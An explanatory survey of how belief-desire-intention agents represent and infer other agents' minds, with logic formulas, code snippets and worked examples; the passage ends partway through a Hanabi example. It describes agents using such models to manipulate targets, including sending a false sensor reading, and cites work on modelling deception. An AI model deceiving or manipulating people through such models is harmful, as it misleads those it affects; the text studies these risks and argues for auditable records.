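# How belief-desire-intention agents model other minds, and the risk of manipulation

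## BDI agents and what it means to model another mind

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that chooses its actions from explicitly stored beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong. Its desires are outcomes for it to bring about, whether or not it has acted on them. Its intentions are the actions or plans it has committed to. Programmers have built such agents since the 1980s for tasks such as managing air traffic, diagnosing faults on the space shuttle and playing characters in training games.

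Some BDI agents also store a description of another agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. Here, the modeller is the agent that holds the description, and the target is the agent it describes. The target may be another program, an animal or a person. A modeller can use its description to predict what the target will do, to fit its own plans around the target's, or to change the target's behaviour. The last use raises the problem of manipulation.

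### Intention as commitment

The design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Bratman argued that intention is a distinct state of mind, which an older account of action left out. On that account, people act because they want something and believe the action will get it. In *BDI Logics*, Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) summarize his point as the claim that a desire only potentially influences conduct, while an intention controls it. In their example, a person can want to see Paris for years and do nothing. Once she intends to go, she settles on a weekend, then on the train, then on the seven o'clock train, and she doesn't readily reconsider the plan. She gives it up if she has made the trip, comes to believe it is impossible, or abandons a larger intention that the trip was meant to serve.

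*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) argues that a rational agent should commit to plans because thinking takes time, and the world may change while the agent thinks. Existing plans reduce the thinking required by giving the agent a definite problem to solve, such as how to get to a meeting, and by filtering out options that conflict with what it has already decided. The filter works even when plans are incomplete. Someone who intends to buy a book can still plan to spend all her cash at lunch, because she might pay for the book by card. If she already intends to pay for it in cash, she can't. A second mechanism overrides the filter when something important enough comes up. How easily it does this has to be a compromise, because an agent that reconsiders its plans at every surprise gains nothing from having them, while one that never reconsiders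 them will miss important changes.

Commitment also makes an agent easier to model. To predict an agent that recomputed its best action at every instant, an observer would need to know nearly everything it believed and wanted. If the agent commits to an intention, knowing that intention is enough to rule out many actions.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this philosophy into logic and then into software. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) represents the future as a branching tree. An agent's beliefs contain the branches it thinks are open. Its goals, which are desires it has chosen to pursue and believes achievable, contain only the branches it wants, and its intentions contain only those it has committed itself to try. Because the three sets are separate, an agent can intend to have a tooth filled and be certain that pain will follow without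 intending the pain. A modeller that treated every consequence its target foresees as intended would therefore misjudge the target's intentions.

The same paper defines three strengths of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also lets go when it stops believing that success is possible, and an open-minded one when it no longer has the goal. The rule for the single-minded agent reads:

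```
INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) →
   inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U ( BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) ) )
```

Here ◇ means "eventually", U means "until", "inevitable" means "on every branch", and "optional" means "on at least one branch". The formula means that an agent that intends φ to come about will keep that intention until it believes φ is true or no longer believes that any branch leads to φ.

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes OASIS, a BDI air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft and several for the airport as a whole. The agent that set the landing order was "single-minded", meaning that it kept its sequence until every aircraft had landed or it no longer believed the next one could meet its assigned time. Under classical decision theory, it would have recalculated the whole sequence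 whenever the wind changed.

### One turn of the cycle

A BDI agent runs in a loop. *BDI Agent Architectures*, by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, distils about thirty years of such systems into a loop of four procedures: collect events, update beliefs, select plans, and execute. Selecting a plan involves deciding what to achieve and how to achieve it, so counting these decisions separately gives five steps. For example, a household robot's desires might include healthy plants and a charged battery.

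1. **Perceive.** A reading arrives from the moisture sensor in the fern's pot, and the robot adds it to its queue of events.
2. **Update beliefs.** The robot deletes "the soil is damp" and stores "the soil is dry".
3. **Select a goal.** The battery is nearly full, so the robot takes up the fern.
4. **Commit to a plan.** The robot searches a library of recipes that its programmers wrote in advance. Each recipe has a trigger and a condition on the robot's current beliefs. One that fits is "fetch the watering can, go to the pot, pour", and the robot adopts it. The recipe is now an intention.
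5. **Act.** The robot carries out one step, fetching the can, and the loop begins again.

At the end of each turn of Rao and Georgeff's loop, the agent drops the goals and intentions it has achieved and those it now believes impossible. The robot executes only one step per turn, so new information can reach it after it commits to a plan and before it finishes. The next reading can end the plan if the owner waters the fern while the robot is fetching the can, or if the reading is faulty.

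### Two rules

For modelling another mind, the full loop is more than most researchers have wanted to write down. Bosse, Memon and Treur, in *Modelling Animal Behaviour Based on Interpretation of Another Animal's Behaviour*, a conference paper of 2007, compress it into two rules. They start from Aristotle's one-step pattern, in which a desire and a belief about means produce an action, and they put an intention in the middle:

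```
desire(D)    ∧ belief(B1)  →  intention(P)
intention(P) ∧ belief(B2)  →  performs(P)
```

The first rule turns a desire into an intention when the agent believes there is a reason for the action, namely that circumstances (B1) are such that P would fulfil D. The second turns the intention into an action when the agent believes there is an opportunity (B2). The arrow means that once the left side has held for a while, the right side comes to hold after some delay.

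For the robot, D is healthy plants, B1 is "the soil is dry", P is watering, and B2 is "there is water in the can". If the soil is dry and the can is empty, the robot intends to water the plants but does not. If the soil is damp and the can is full, it never forms the intention. The two cases look identical from across the room, which is the basic difficulty in working out a mind from behaviour.

Bosse and colleagues concede that there is no general method for generating desires, so the programmer has to supply them case by case. The two rules also don't weigh one intention against another or make an intention resist reconsideration, so they omit most of what Bratman thought intentions were for. The resulting model is a short causal chain in which each link depends on a belief, so one agent can easily store it as a theory of another.

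### Theory of mind

Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others, and to predict behaviour from them, a theory of mind. Leslie (1994) credits David Premack and Guy Woodruff with introducing the term in 1978. The standard test is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner gave to children between three and nine in an experiment published in 1983 (PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry reprints their abstract). A child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone moves the object while the character is away, and the child is asked where the character will look for it. Children who go by where the object really is name the new place. To name the old place, a child has to distinguish what is true from what the character believes. Leslie reports that children can do this by about age four.

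Psychologists disagree about what passing the classic false-belief task proves. William Fabricius tried a version in which Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue box, and his mother comes in but leaves it there. According to Medical Xpress (2021), young children then predict that Maxi will look in the wrong box. Fabricius thinks they tie knowing to the present situation and do not grasp that Maxi might remember. If he is right, they can pass the classic task by reasoning that Maxi cannot see the chocolate and so will get it wrong, and they come to understand belief only at six or seven. Similarly, a program can give the right answer about a false belief without storing anything that deserves to be called a belief.

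*Logic and Social Cognition* (Verbrugge, 2009) divides theory of mind into orders. Zero-order reasoning concerns facts about the world, and each higher order concerns reasoning of the order below. "Alice knows that Bob wrote the novel" is a first-order attribution, and "Bob knows that Alice knows he wrote it" is second-order. Orders are counted from whoever makes the attribution, so when Bob himself thinks "Alice knows I wrote it", his attribution is first-order.

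Verbrugge's best illustration is a card game that the logician Johan van Benthem played with three children in an Amsterdam museum. Ann held white, Bob blue and Carol red, and each saw only their own card. Ann asked Bob whether he had red. Before answering, Bob could name all three cards, because Ann would not have asked if she held red herself, so she had white and Carol had red. This was first-order reasoning, since Bob used Ann's question to infer what she did not know. When Bob answered no, Ann could work out the rest from the facts alone. A child in the audience who then thought "Bob knows that Carol doesn't know his card" would have been reasoning at second order, which children aged eight to ten often find hard in games.

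Reasoning at higher orders also takes more computation. In *The Great Deceivers*, Dias, Aylett and colleagues (2013) calculate that an agent in a group of three needs six models of others to reason at second order, fourteen at third and thirty at fourth.

Verbrugge also objects to BDI logics as models of people because the usual semantics makes every agent know all logical truths. Rao and Georgeff acknowledged this flaw in their own system in 1991. A program that models a human teammate this way will predict conclusions that she never draws.

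### Rules about a mind, or a copy of one's own

Philosophers and psychologists have two explanations of how people predict a target's next action from its beliefs. According to theory-theory, people apply a body of knowledge about how minds work. According to simulation theory, they run their own reasoning on the target's supposed beliefs and goals.

Both theories translate directly into code. Suppose a second program in the house has to predict whether the robot will water the fern. If it is built on theory-theory, it stores rules about the robot ("if it believes the soil is dry, it will intend to water") and applies them. If it is built on simulation theory, it feeds "the soil is dry" into a copy of its own plan selection and uses the result as its prediction. Dias and colleagues used simulation. They cite a comparison by Maaike Harbers and John-Jules Meyer in which the two approaches produced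 nearly the same outcomes and differed mainly in ease of programming, with simulation reusing more code. The approaches can still fail in different ways. Stored rules can be missing or out of date, while the simulating agents of Dias and colleagues assume that everyone else infers by the same rules as they do, so they will mispredict a target that reasons differently.

Either way, the modeller attributes beliefs to something whose insides it cannot see. What entitles it to do so? Most of this work relies, openly or not, on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of interpreting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. Bosse and colleagues adopt the stance in an instrumentalist spirit, which means that the attribution is a tool for prediction. Their modeller may store "the predator believes the prey is slow" without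 any claim that the animal literally has such a belief. The attribution is good if the predictions are good. (In their simulation the question hardly arises, because they programmed the predator with the same two rules.)

The term "two-level" describes two different kinds of agent in this literature, and a result about one kind is not evidence about the other. Bosse and colleagues call their agent "two-level" because it uses BDI concepts twice, once for the modeller's own beliefs, desires and intentions and once for those it attributes to the target. In the terms used above, that is a first-order theory of mind. Dias and colleagues use the term for an agent that also models what the target thinks about the modeller, which is a second-order theory of mind.

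### What the models are for

The most obvious reason to build such agents is cooperation. Verbrugge describes a negotiation that collapses even though a deal good for both sides existed, and a rescue in which a software agent waits for a teammate's action that never comes. In each case, someone lacked a usable model of what someone else knew or intended to do.

Training software needs characters whose behavior makes sense to a human player, including characters who hide things. Dias and colleagues built theirs for a game that prepares children aged nine to eleven for clashes between groups that play by different rules. In *BDI agents in social simulations*, a 2016 survey, Adam and Gaudou also recommend BDI agents for social simulation, in which researchers study a crowd or a society by running many artificial people at once. Because people already explain themselves in terms of beliefs, desires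 and intentions, experts can state what they know in those terms, and the agents can use them to explain what they did. Rao and Georgeff had already seen a practical benefit in an air-combat simulator, where changing tactics took less than a day instead of two months after plans replaced FORTRAN rules for pilots' reasoning. Adam and Gaudou admit that BDI agents are complex and heavy, and that treating people as particles may be enough for some simulations, such as those of crowd movement.

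A model built for any of these purposes can also be used for manipulation, though none of them requires it. Bosse and colleagues distinguish two ways to exploit a theory of mind: predicting behaviour to prepare for it, and affecting behaviour by arranging the circumstances that lead to it. To affect behaviour, the modeller only needs to add a desire about the target and reason backwards along the two rules. Suppose the second program in the house wants the robot not to water the fern today. Watering depends on an intention, which depends on the belief that the soil is dry. The program can truthfully report that the owner watered the fern an hour ago, or it can send a false moisture reading. Either message stops the robot, and the program uses the same model and inference to choose it.

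Bosse and colleagues call all of these moves "manipulation", and the full title of their companion paper, *A Two-Level BDI-Agent Model for Theory of Mind* (2007), refers to the model's "use in social manipulation". They use the word broadly. In their main example, a prey animal "manipulates" a predator partly by running fast where the predator can see it, which gives the predator a true belief.

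## Choosing how to represent another agent's mind

The two rules of Bosse and colleagues are enough for a prey animal that has to predict one predator. In other tasks, a modeller may have to record that its target has no opinion about something, track what one target thinks of another, or act when it is only fairly sure what the target believes. No single representation does all of this efficiently. The choice of representation also affects how easily a person can check afterwards which belief the modeller was trying to change.

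### Statements in a belief base

A list of statements is the simplest representation. Jason, a programming language for BDI agents, keeps an agent's beliefs in such a list, called a belief base. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, extended it with statements about what other agents believe. If a is the modeller and b the target, a's belief base can contain these entries:

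```
believes(b, p)                 a believes that b believes p
believes(b, ¬p)                a believes that b believes p is false
¬believes(b, p)                a believes that b does not believe p
¬believes(b, ¬p)               a believes that b does not believe p is false
believes(b, inference(q, p))   a believes that b can infer q from p
```

The position of the negation sign changes the meaning. A robot that believes the soil is not dry has an opinion about the soil, but a robot that does not believe the soil is dry may never have checked it.

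Jason also has two kinds of negation. The sign ¬ needs positive support: a must have stored or derived the negative statement. The word `not` needs only a failed search, so `not(p)` succeeds whenever a cannot find or derive p. With both available, a can distinguish between the target's ignorance and its own:

```
ignorant_about(b, p)            :-  ¬believes(b, p)    &  ¬believes(b, ¬p)
ignorant_about(believes(b, p))  :-  not(believes(b, p)) & not(¬believes(b, p))
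```

The sign `:-` means "if". The upper rule covers the case in which a knows that b has no view on p, and the lower one covers the case in which a does not know whether b believes p. Suppose the second program in the house has to predict whether the robot will water the fern. If it knows that the robot has never had a reading from the fern's pot, it can store both negative statements and predict that the robot will leave the fern alone, because the robot lacks the belief that would produce the intention. If the second program has only just started up, it has no entries about the robot's beliefs and should make no prediction. If it treated the two cases as the same, it would conclude from its own lack of information that the robot lacks the belief.

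Sarkadi and colleagues take that risk in one part of their formal model. When their modeller finds no rule by which the target could draw a given conclusion from an answer, it infers that the target has no such rule. This inference is safe only if the modeller has a complete list of the target's rules.

The `inference` entry lets a attribute to b reasoning that a itself rejects. The robot might infer from drooping leaves that a fern needs water, while the second program's own rules account for the fact that too much water also makes leaves droop. Because the second program stores the first rule as the robot's, it can predict when the robot will wrongly conclude that a fern needs water, without drawing that conclusion itself.

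Someone or something still has to fill the list. Jason labels each belief with its source, as in `safe(car1)[source(seller)]`, and a further rule lets a conclude that whoever told it something also believes it. The rule takes sincerity for granted, so a buyer that used it would credit a lying seller with believing the lie. To find out what b does *not* believe, a usually has to ask. (TomAbd, an agent model from 2023, works back from what the target does to beliefs that would explain it.)

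The list takes little storage, since it grows only with what a has learned. The programmer's work is the larger burden. These entries cover beliefs and inferences, so a modeller that also needs the target's desires and intentions needs more predicates, and rules to connect them. The notation allows nested entries such as `believes(b, believes(a, p))`, but the rule that applies b's inferences to b's beliefs does not apply inside the inner term, so the programmer has to add rules for each further order of theory of mind.

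### Copies of the modeller

Writing out a target's rules one by one is unnecessary if the target reasons much as the modeller does. In *Modeling agents with a theory of mind*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2009) tried both stored rules and simulation, and preferred simulation. Their application was training software for firefighting and crisis management, where a virtual character should respond to what the other players seem to know and intend. Dias and colleagues add a reason to prefer simulation: stored rules commit the modeller to one symbolic format for the target's mind, whereas a copy can hold whatever the modeller's own architecture holds.

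Dias and colleagues call each copy a Model of Other. It contains its own beliefs, its own inference rules and further Models of Others, so the models form a tree. A rule or goal can refer to any branch by its path. In their version of the party game Werewolf, in which the players try to identify a liar among them, `A:B:Suspects(A)` is true for an agent if its model of A contains a model of B in which B suspects A.

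When something happens, the agent works down the tree and checks whether the character in each model perceived the event, and whether the character one step up the branch saw that character and so has grounds to think it perceived the event. If either check fails, the agent stops updating that branch. Suppose A, B and C all witness an event, but A knows that B cannot see C. A updates its model of B and its model of C, but not the model of C inside its model of B, because B has no reason to think that C noticed. Whispers need a special rule that passes the information only to the listener. The same procedure handles the false-belief task. A character who has left the room does not perceive the object being moved, so the agent's model of that character keeps the old location.

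The tree grows quickly. In a group of n agents, A needs a model of each of the n − 1 others. Each of those contains models of n − 1 agents, A among them, and so on down to order k:

```
models per agent = (n−1) + (n−1)² + … + (n−1)^k
```

For three agents at second order, this gives 2 + 4 = 6. Larger groups fare much worse:

| Agents in the group | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
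| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 84 | 340 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 819 | 7,380 |

These counts are for one agent. If all five players in a game of Werewolf are programs that reason at second order, they maintain a hundred models in total. Each model also runs its own inferences on every reasoning cycle.

To limit the resources this takes, Dias and colleagues left goal selection and planning out of the copies, which run only the perception and belief-update steps of the BDI loop. An agent can therefore use its copy of B to work out what B will conclude from an event, but not what B will plan to do about it. An agent that has to anticipate plans needs a fuller copy, which takes more resources at every node of the tree.

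### Possible worlds

A copy also holds one definite set of beliefs, which is awkward when the modeller knows that the target knows something but not what it is. At the start of van Benthem's card game, Ann holds white and can see that Bob has looked at his card. She knows that he knows its colour, but she doesn't know whether it is blue or red. She therefore shouldn't add either `believes(bob, blue)` or `believes(bob, red)` to her belief base, and she would have to run two copies of Bob to simulate him.

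Modal logics of belief handle this directly. They write "X believes φ" as B_X φ, and the operator can be nested, so Ann's position is B_Ann(B_Bob blue ∨ B_Bob red), where ∨ means "or". Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues (2025), in *TOMA*, use a standard version of the semantics. It consists of a set of possible worlds, a record of which facts hold in each, and a relation for each agent that links every world to the worlds the agent considers possible from there. The definition of belief is then:

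```
B_X φ is true at world w   if and only if
φ is true at every world that X's relation links to w
```

Ann considers two worlds possible: one where Bob holds blue and Carol holds red, and one where Bob holds red and Carol holds blue. In any world where Bob holds blue, he considers only worlds where he holds blue possible, so he believes he holds blue. Likewise, wherever he holds red, he believes he holds red. "Bob believes he holds blue or Bob believes he holds red" is therefore true in both of Ann's worlds, so she believes it. "Bob believes he holds blue" is true in only one of them, so she does not believe it.

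The notation can also express the two kinds of ignorance that are distinguished in Jason by two negations. If a knows that b has no view on p, the formula is B_a(¬B_b p ∧ ¬B_b ¬p), where ∧ means "and". If a does not know whether b believes p, it is ¬B_a B_b p ∧ ¬B_a ¬B_b p. Only the second formula has negations before B_a, outside a's belief.

This precision depends on the assumption that agents reason perfectly, which follows from the definition of belief. Suppose X believes φ and also believes that φ implies ψ. Both are true at every world X considers possible, so ψ is true at all of them too, and X believes ψ. Repeating this argument shows that X believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, however long the proof. Verbrugge's objection to BDI logics therefore applies fully here. The definition also holds at every world, so each agent believes that the others reason perfectly too.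 In the logic, Bob can name all three cards once Ann asks whether he has red, but a real six-year-old might just answer no without making that inference.

Erdogan and colleagues add the usual conditions that an agent never believes a contradiction and is never wrong about which beliefs it has, though people can violate both.

Listing the worlds also takes a lot of computation. Three cards dealt to three players give six possible deals, but twenty independent yes-or-no facts give more than a million combinations, and worlds that differ only in what someone believes add to that total. A program can avoid listing them by deriving conclusions from rules as it needs them, as Erdogan and colleagues do. It then draws only the conclusions it has time for, but it still doesn't model which ones a particular person would miss.

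### Probabilities, and an agent that models nobody

Possible worlds record that Ann cannot rule out red, but not how likely she thinks it is, which an agent that has to act on a guess often needs to know. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that cannot see the state of the world directly. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, revises the probabilities as observations arrive, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

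Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended this in 2005 to interactive POMDPs, in which the uncertain state includes the other agent's mind. In the two-agent case, the modeller's belief b has this form:

```
level 0:   b is a probability distribution over S
level l:   b is a probability distribution over S × Θ(l−1)
```

S is the set of states of the world, and Θ(l−1) is the set of possible "types" of the target one level down. A type combines the target's beliefs with its possible actions, what it can observe and what it finds rewarding. A level-2 modeller assigns probabilities to the types of level-1 targets, which assign probabilities to the types of level-0 agents. The recursion stops there because a level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world and treats everyone else's actions as noise. Levels here match orders of theory of mind, so a level-2 modeller reasons at second order.

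Suppose the second program in the house assigns a probability of 0.7 to the robot believing the soil is dry and 0.3 to it believing the soil is damp. If the robot believes the soil is dry, the program sets the probability that it waters the fern at 0.9, since the can may be empty. If the robot believes the soil is damp, the program sets it at 0.05 to allow for a malfunction. The overall probability of watering is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645. The program can weigh this probability against the harm of watering the fern twice, whereas a program with only `believes` and `¬believes` would have to choose one or leave the robot's belief unspecified.

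The number of planning problems multiplies with each level of modelling. If a level-1 modeller considers ten types of target, it must solve ten level-0 problems before it can predict anything. At level 2, each of the ten candidate targets is considering ten types, so there are a hundred level-0 problems, and at level 3 there are a thousand. Programmers can reduce the number by considering fewer types, but they may leave out the true one. Erdogan and colleagues credit the approach with precise reasoning under uncertainty and success in simple settings, but they expect it to need a great deal of data and computation where people and agents interact continuously.

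The level-0 agent is also a source of error. A level-1 modeller assumes that its target never thinks about the modeller, so it will misread a target that is bluffing. Although a type contains beliefs and something like desires (the rewards), it contains no intentions in Bratman's sense. The modelled target recomputes its best action at every step, so the observer loses the advantage that commitment would give it. PsychSim, a simulation tool that also combines nested beliefs with decision theory, has found more use in planning influence.

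### Roles and norms as shortcuts

Erdogan and colleagues propose to store less. In their running example, a computer "agent doctor", A, works with a human doctor, D, on the diagnosis of a patient, C. Over months, A could accumulate thousands of beliefs about D. Their model, TOMA, condenses such beliefs into a few abstractions, chiefly trust, and derives the abstractions from people's roles and from social norms. One rule reads:

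```
B_A( Doctor(D) ∧ MedicalCollaboration(A, D) → Trust(A, D) )
```

By this rule, A trusts D at their first meeting because she is a doctor and they are working on the same case. If they were bidding against each other at an auction, her profession would be no reason to trust her. A holds the rule as a belief, not as knowledge, so it can give the rule up. Using the rule is faster than learning from data because A needs no history of dealings with D.

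TOMA does not assume that D grants trust on the same terms. She might require A to be a doctor, to communicate well and to have useful medical capabilities, so A keeps a separate rule about her:

```
B_A( B_D Doctor(A) ∧ B_D GoodCommunication(A, D) ∧ B_D Capabilities(A)
     → Trust(D, A) )
```

If D then begins to question A's every decision, A infers that she no longer believes in its capabilities and stops believing that she trusts it. If D makes critical mistakes, A stops trusting her. A updates its abstractions only for changes this large and misses smaller ones by design, because rechecking everything would use up the time that the abstractions save.

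Abstractions are not always useful. Erdogan and colleagues say that a game such as rock-paper-scissors involves too few beliefs to be worth condensing, that an agent in a static setting may derive its abstractions once and never need the rules again, and that the rules may become cumbersome in a setting that changes very fast. They also warn of oversimplification, and one of their examples shows how this could happen. A's diagnosis, which comes from test results, conflicts with D's. A knows that the patient does not trust D, which could have made D's interview with him less reliable. Under one norm, A should argue, but high trust in D overrides the norm, and A accepts D's diagnosis. An agent that reasoned from the individual beliefs would have had grounds to object.

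TOMA is supported only by worked examples like this one, not by an experiment. The paper also leaves open how an agent should generally settle conflicts between abstractions.

### Letting a language model write the record

All these representations require somebody to write the target's beliefs in a formal notation, but people mostly reveal their beliefs in conversation. Language models, which are neural networks that read and produce text, can avoid this step by working from the conversation directly. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) surveyed 98 papers that combine machine learning with BDI agents and found that 50 used a language model. They counted any system whose parts they could map onto beliefs, desires or intentions, even if its designers never used those words, so the number of BDI agents in the strict sense is far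 below 98.

A cautious design uses a neural network only for translation. Agiollo and Omicini describe a 2023 conversational agent by Ichida and Meneguzzi in which the network turns a person's prompt into beliefs about what the person is requesting. The agent stores these beliefs in a form of AgentSpeak, the language that Jason extends, and ordinary BDI rules can then use them. If the agent misunderstands someone, a programmer can check the stored belief to see whether the error came from the translation or from a rule.

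Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-agent*, hand over much more. In their simulations, two language-model agents hold a conversation. The target has a fixed belief, desire and intention, which a language model has drawn from a real dialogue, and the modeller has to work them out. It stores three candidate descriptions of the target, each in plain English with a confidence attached. In a conversation about giving to charity, one description might read:

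```
belief:      most of the money goes on administration
desire:      to help children directly
intention:   to decline politely
confidence:  0.6
```

The language model writes nearly everything in this record. It writes the candidates after the target's opening remark. On each later turn, it predicts what the target will say if the top candidate is right, and a separate model scores how closely the real remark matches the prediction. The language model then writes a plan for revising the candidates and, in another call, rewrites them and their confidences. Finally, it writes the modeller's reply from the top candidate and the conversation so far.

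Three annotators compared the modeller's final descriptions with the target's real ones. In the persuasion dialogues, GPT-4 with the full updating method had a precision (the share of positive judgements that were correct) of 0.55 for beliefs, 0.53 for desires and 0.39 for intentions. In dialogues where the target wanted empathy, the figures were 0.47, 0.38 and 0.33. Precision was lowest for intentions in both, and in the empathy dialogues a simpler method did better on them, scoring 0.41. These numbers are hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues give 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 5 as the cut-off for a match, which is either very lenient or a misprint. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the figures don't show what a current model would achieve.

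The loss of inspectability does not depend on how accurate the model is. If a Jason agent comes to believe that b believes q, a programmer can trace that entry to the rule and premises that produced it. ToM-agent's record looks easier to read than anything in Jason, but the step from the conversation to each entry takes place inside the network. The written plan includes a reason for each revision, but nothing guarantees that this reason produced the revision. The confidence is also just text the model produced, and no rule of probability fixes how much a given remark should change it.

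A more serious problem is that the record may not fully explain the agent's behaviour. When composing a reply, the network's input includes the whole conversation as well as the top candidate. The reply can therefore draw on something the record omits, such as a worry the target mentioned three turns earlier. An auditor who read only the record could miss the basis of the influence, and correcting a false entry might not change the next reply.

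A language model is likely to go wrong when the target differs from most people, whereas a copy of the modeller goes wrong when the target differs from the modeller. When Yang and colleagues used a language model to generate minds for their simulated targets, unusual personal beliefs were hard to obtain because the model drifted towards common sense. They had to instruct it to produce beliefs with the opposite meaning. A modeller that uses the same network to describe a real person may well drift in the same direction.

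Few designers have built in a check on such errors. Only seven of the 98 papers that Agiollo and Omicini surveyed deal with belief revision, the step at which an agent notices that new information contradicts its beliefs. Most of those seven convert observations into beliefs without resolving conflicts. Agiollo and Omicini recommend a hybrid in which a network quickly flags possible contradictions and a symbolic program verifies the result. They also warn against a trend that Alessandro Ricci and colleagues call "eliminativism", in which designers find that a language model performs well without explicit beliefs, desires or intentions and stop representing them, which leaves an auditor without even an unreliable record to read.

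### Which one to use

The table starts from the job the modeller has to do.

| The modeller needs to | Start with | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| track a few known facts about a target | predicates | whether a missing entry means "no" or "unknown" |
| predict the conclusions of a target that reasons as it does | copies of itself | the size of the group, and whether the copies need to plan |
| reason about who knows what without knowing the details | modal logic | whether the target would really draw the conclusions |
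| weigh risks when unsure what the target believes | an interactive POMDP | how many types of target it must consider |
| work with strangers in familiar roles | abstractions | what happens when someone does not fit the role |
| follow open conversation | a language model that writes into one of the forms above | whether the replies depend on the record |

An agent can combine these approaches. For example, it might keep copies of the minds of the two people it negotiates with and use a role-based rule for everyone else. It should add another order of theory of mind only where a decision depends on it, since in a group of ten, going from first to second order increases the number of copies each agent keeps from 9 to 90.

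Another reason to prefer explicit entries is that they make the agent's influence on people easier to review. With predicates, the agent can log that it sent a message to make `believes(b, p)` true, and a reviewer can check whether the agent itself believed p. A path in a tree of copies serves the same purpose. If a language model has to write the messages, the designer can still require it to record the belief each message is meant to change before writing it, and then test whether editing that record changes the message.

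## Inferring what another agent believes, wants and intends

Whatever representation a modeller uses, it has to infer the target's mental states from what the target sees and does. Perceptions are easier to interpret than actions, because seeing an event usually changes a belief directly. An action depends on both a belief and a desire, and the modeller can observe neither.

### Working from what the target saw

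Dias and colleagues' agents update a nested model only if it passes the two visibility checks described earlier. These checks use information from a component called the Eye Direction Detector, which is based on the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's account of mindreading. For each event, the detector lists which characters perceived it and which saw one another.

In the earlier example, where B cannot see C but everyone can otherwise see everyone else, A updates five of its six models:

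```
A's model of B                    update
A's model of B's model of A       update
A's model of B's model of C       leave unchanged (B did not see C)
A's model of C                    update
A's model of C's model of A       update
A's model of C's model of B       update
```

The agent then applies each updated model's own inference rules. In Werewolf, one rule makes a player suspect anyone who accuses them. When C accuses B aloud, A therefore infers that B suspects C, even though B has said nothing.

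The Eye Direction Detector treats a character as having perceived an event if the character is within a certain radius or in the same place as the agent, unless the programmer has written an exception, such as the one for whispers. Despite its name, it doesn't check where the character is looking, so it can record a character whose back was turned as having seen something it missed. The agent's model of a character can also go out of date if the character later learns about an event from someone the agent did not overhear.

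### Recognizing a plan

Knowing what a target has seen does not reveal what it is trying to do. Rao and Murray (1994), in *Multi-Agent Mental-State Recognition and its Application to Air-Combat Modelling*, addressed this problem for simulated fighter pilots who had to work out their opponents' tactics. Most earlier systems treated recognition as planning in reverse, starting from the observed actions and building up to a plan that would explain them. Rao and Murray's agents start from a goal and work down through its plans to individual actions, just as they do when they act. The difference is that each plan can run in two modes:

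| Part of the plan | Executing | Recognizing |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | Perform it | Watch for the other agent to perform it |
| A goal that several plans could achieve | Try the plans one after another | Watch for all of the plans at once |
| Steps that are all required | Succeed when every step is done | Succeed after observing every step |

In their example, two blue aircraft meet two red ones. The red aircraft might separate and approach from both sides, which is a pincer intercept, or stay together and approach from one side, which is a cut-off intercept. The blue leader works out which it is as follows:

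1. It adopts the desire to recognize a pincer or a cut-off intercept by the red team.
2. It adopts four recognition plans at once, since either manoeuvre can come from the left or the right.
3. It watches for the first actions in those plans and sees the red leader come within a set range on the left and the other red aircraft do so on the right.
4. It watches for the next actions and sees both aircraft close to a shorter range.
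5. It concludes that the red leader wants to perform a pincer intercept from the left, and stores this as a belief.

The blue leader can then choose its own manoeuvre based on that belief. It responds to a pincer with a cut-off, and would have chosen a pincer if it had inferred a cut-off.

Because recognition is an intention like any other, the agent can suspend it when something more urgent happens, such as the arrival of more enemy aircraft. But the agent also has to decide to watch for a manoeuvre before the manoeuvre starts, or it will miss it even if the right plan is in its library. Rao and Murray call this attentiveness, and it limits computation.

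The method assumes that the modeller has a correct and complete library of the target's plans, and that only a few of them are plausible in any situation. Both assumptions are reasonable for pilots trained in a fixed set of tactics, but much less so for a stranger in a kitchen. Rao and Murray trace their algorithm through the intercept example but report no figures for how often it identifies the right plan.

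### Working back from an action to a belief

A modeller can also learn about the world from a target's action. If the household robot fetches the watering can, a program that knows the robot's rules can infer that the robot believes the soil is dry. If the robot's sensor is reliable, the program can also infer that the soil probably is dry, without checking the pot.

This kind of inference is called abduction. It uses a rule and a result to infer a condition that would explain the result. If the rule is that the robot fetches the can when it believes the soil is dry, then an observer who sees it fetch the can may infer that it believes this. Deduction would use the same rule to predict from the belief that the robot will fetch the can. The explanation reached by abduction is only a possibility, because the robot might be fetching the can to clean it.

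TomAbd combines abduction with a change of perspective. Montes, Luck and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Abductive Reasoning in Agent-Oriented Programming*, describe how it works and summarize their tests of it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Two to five players try to build five coloured stacks, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints. A hint names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one player's hand. Hints use up a shared supply of tokens, so players try to convey more than a hint's literal content.

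For example, Alice tells Cathy that her rightmost card is her only red one. The red stack has reached 3. A TomAbd agent playing as Cathy would reason in these steps:

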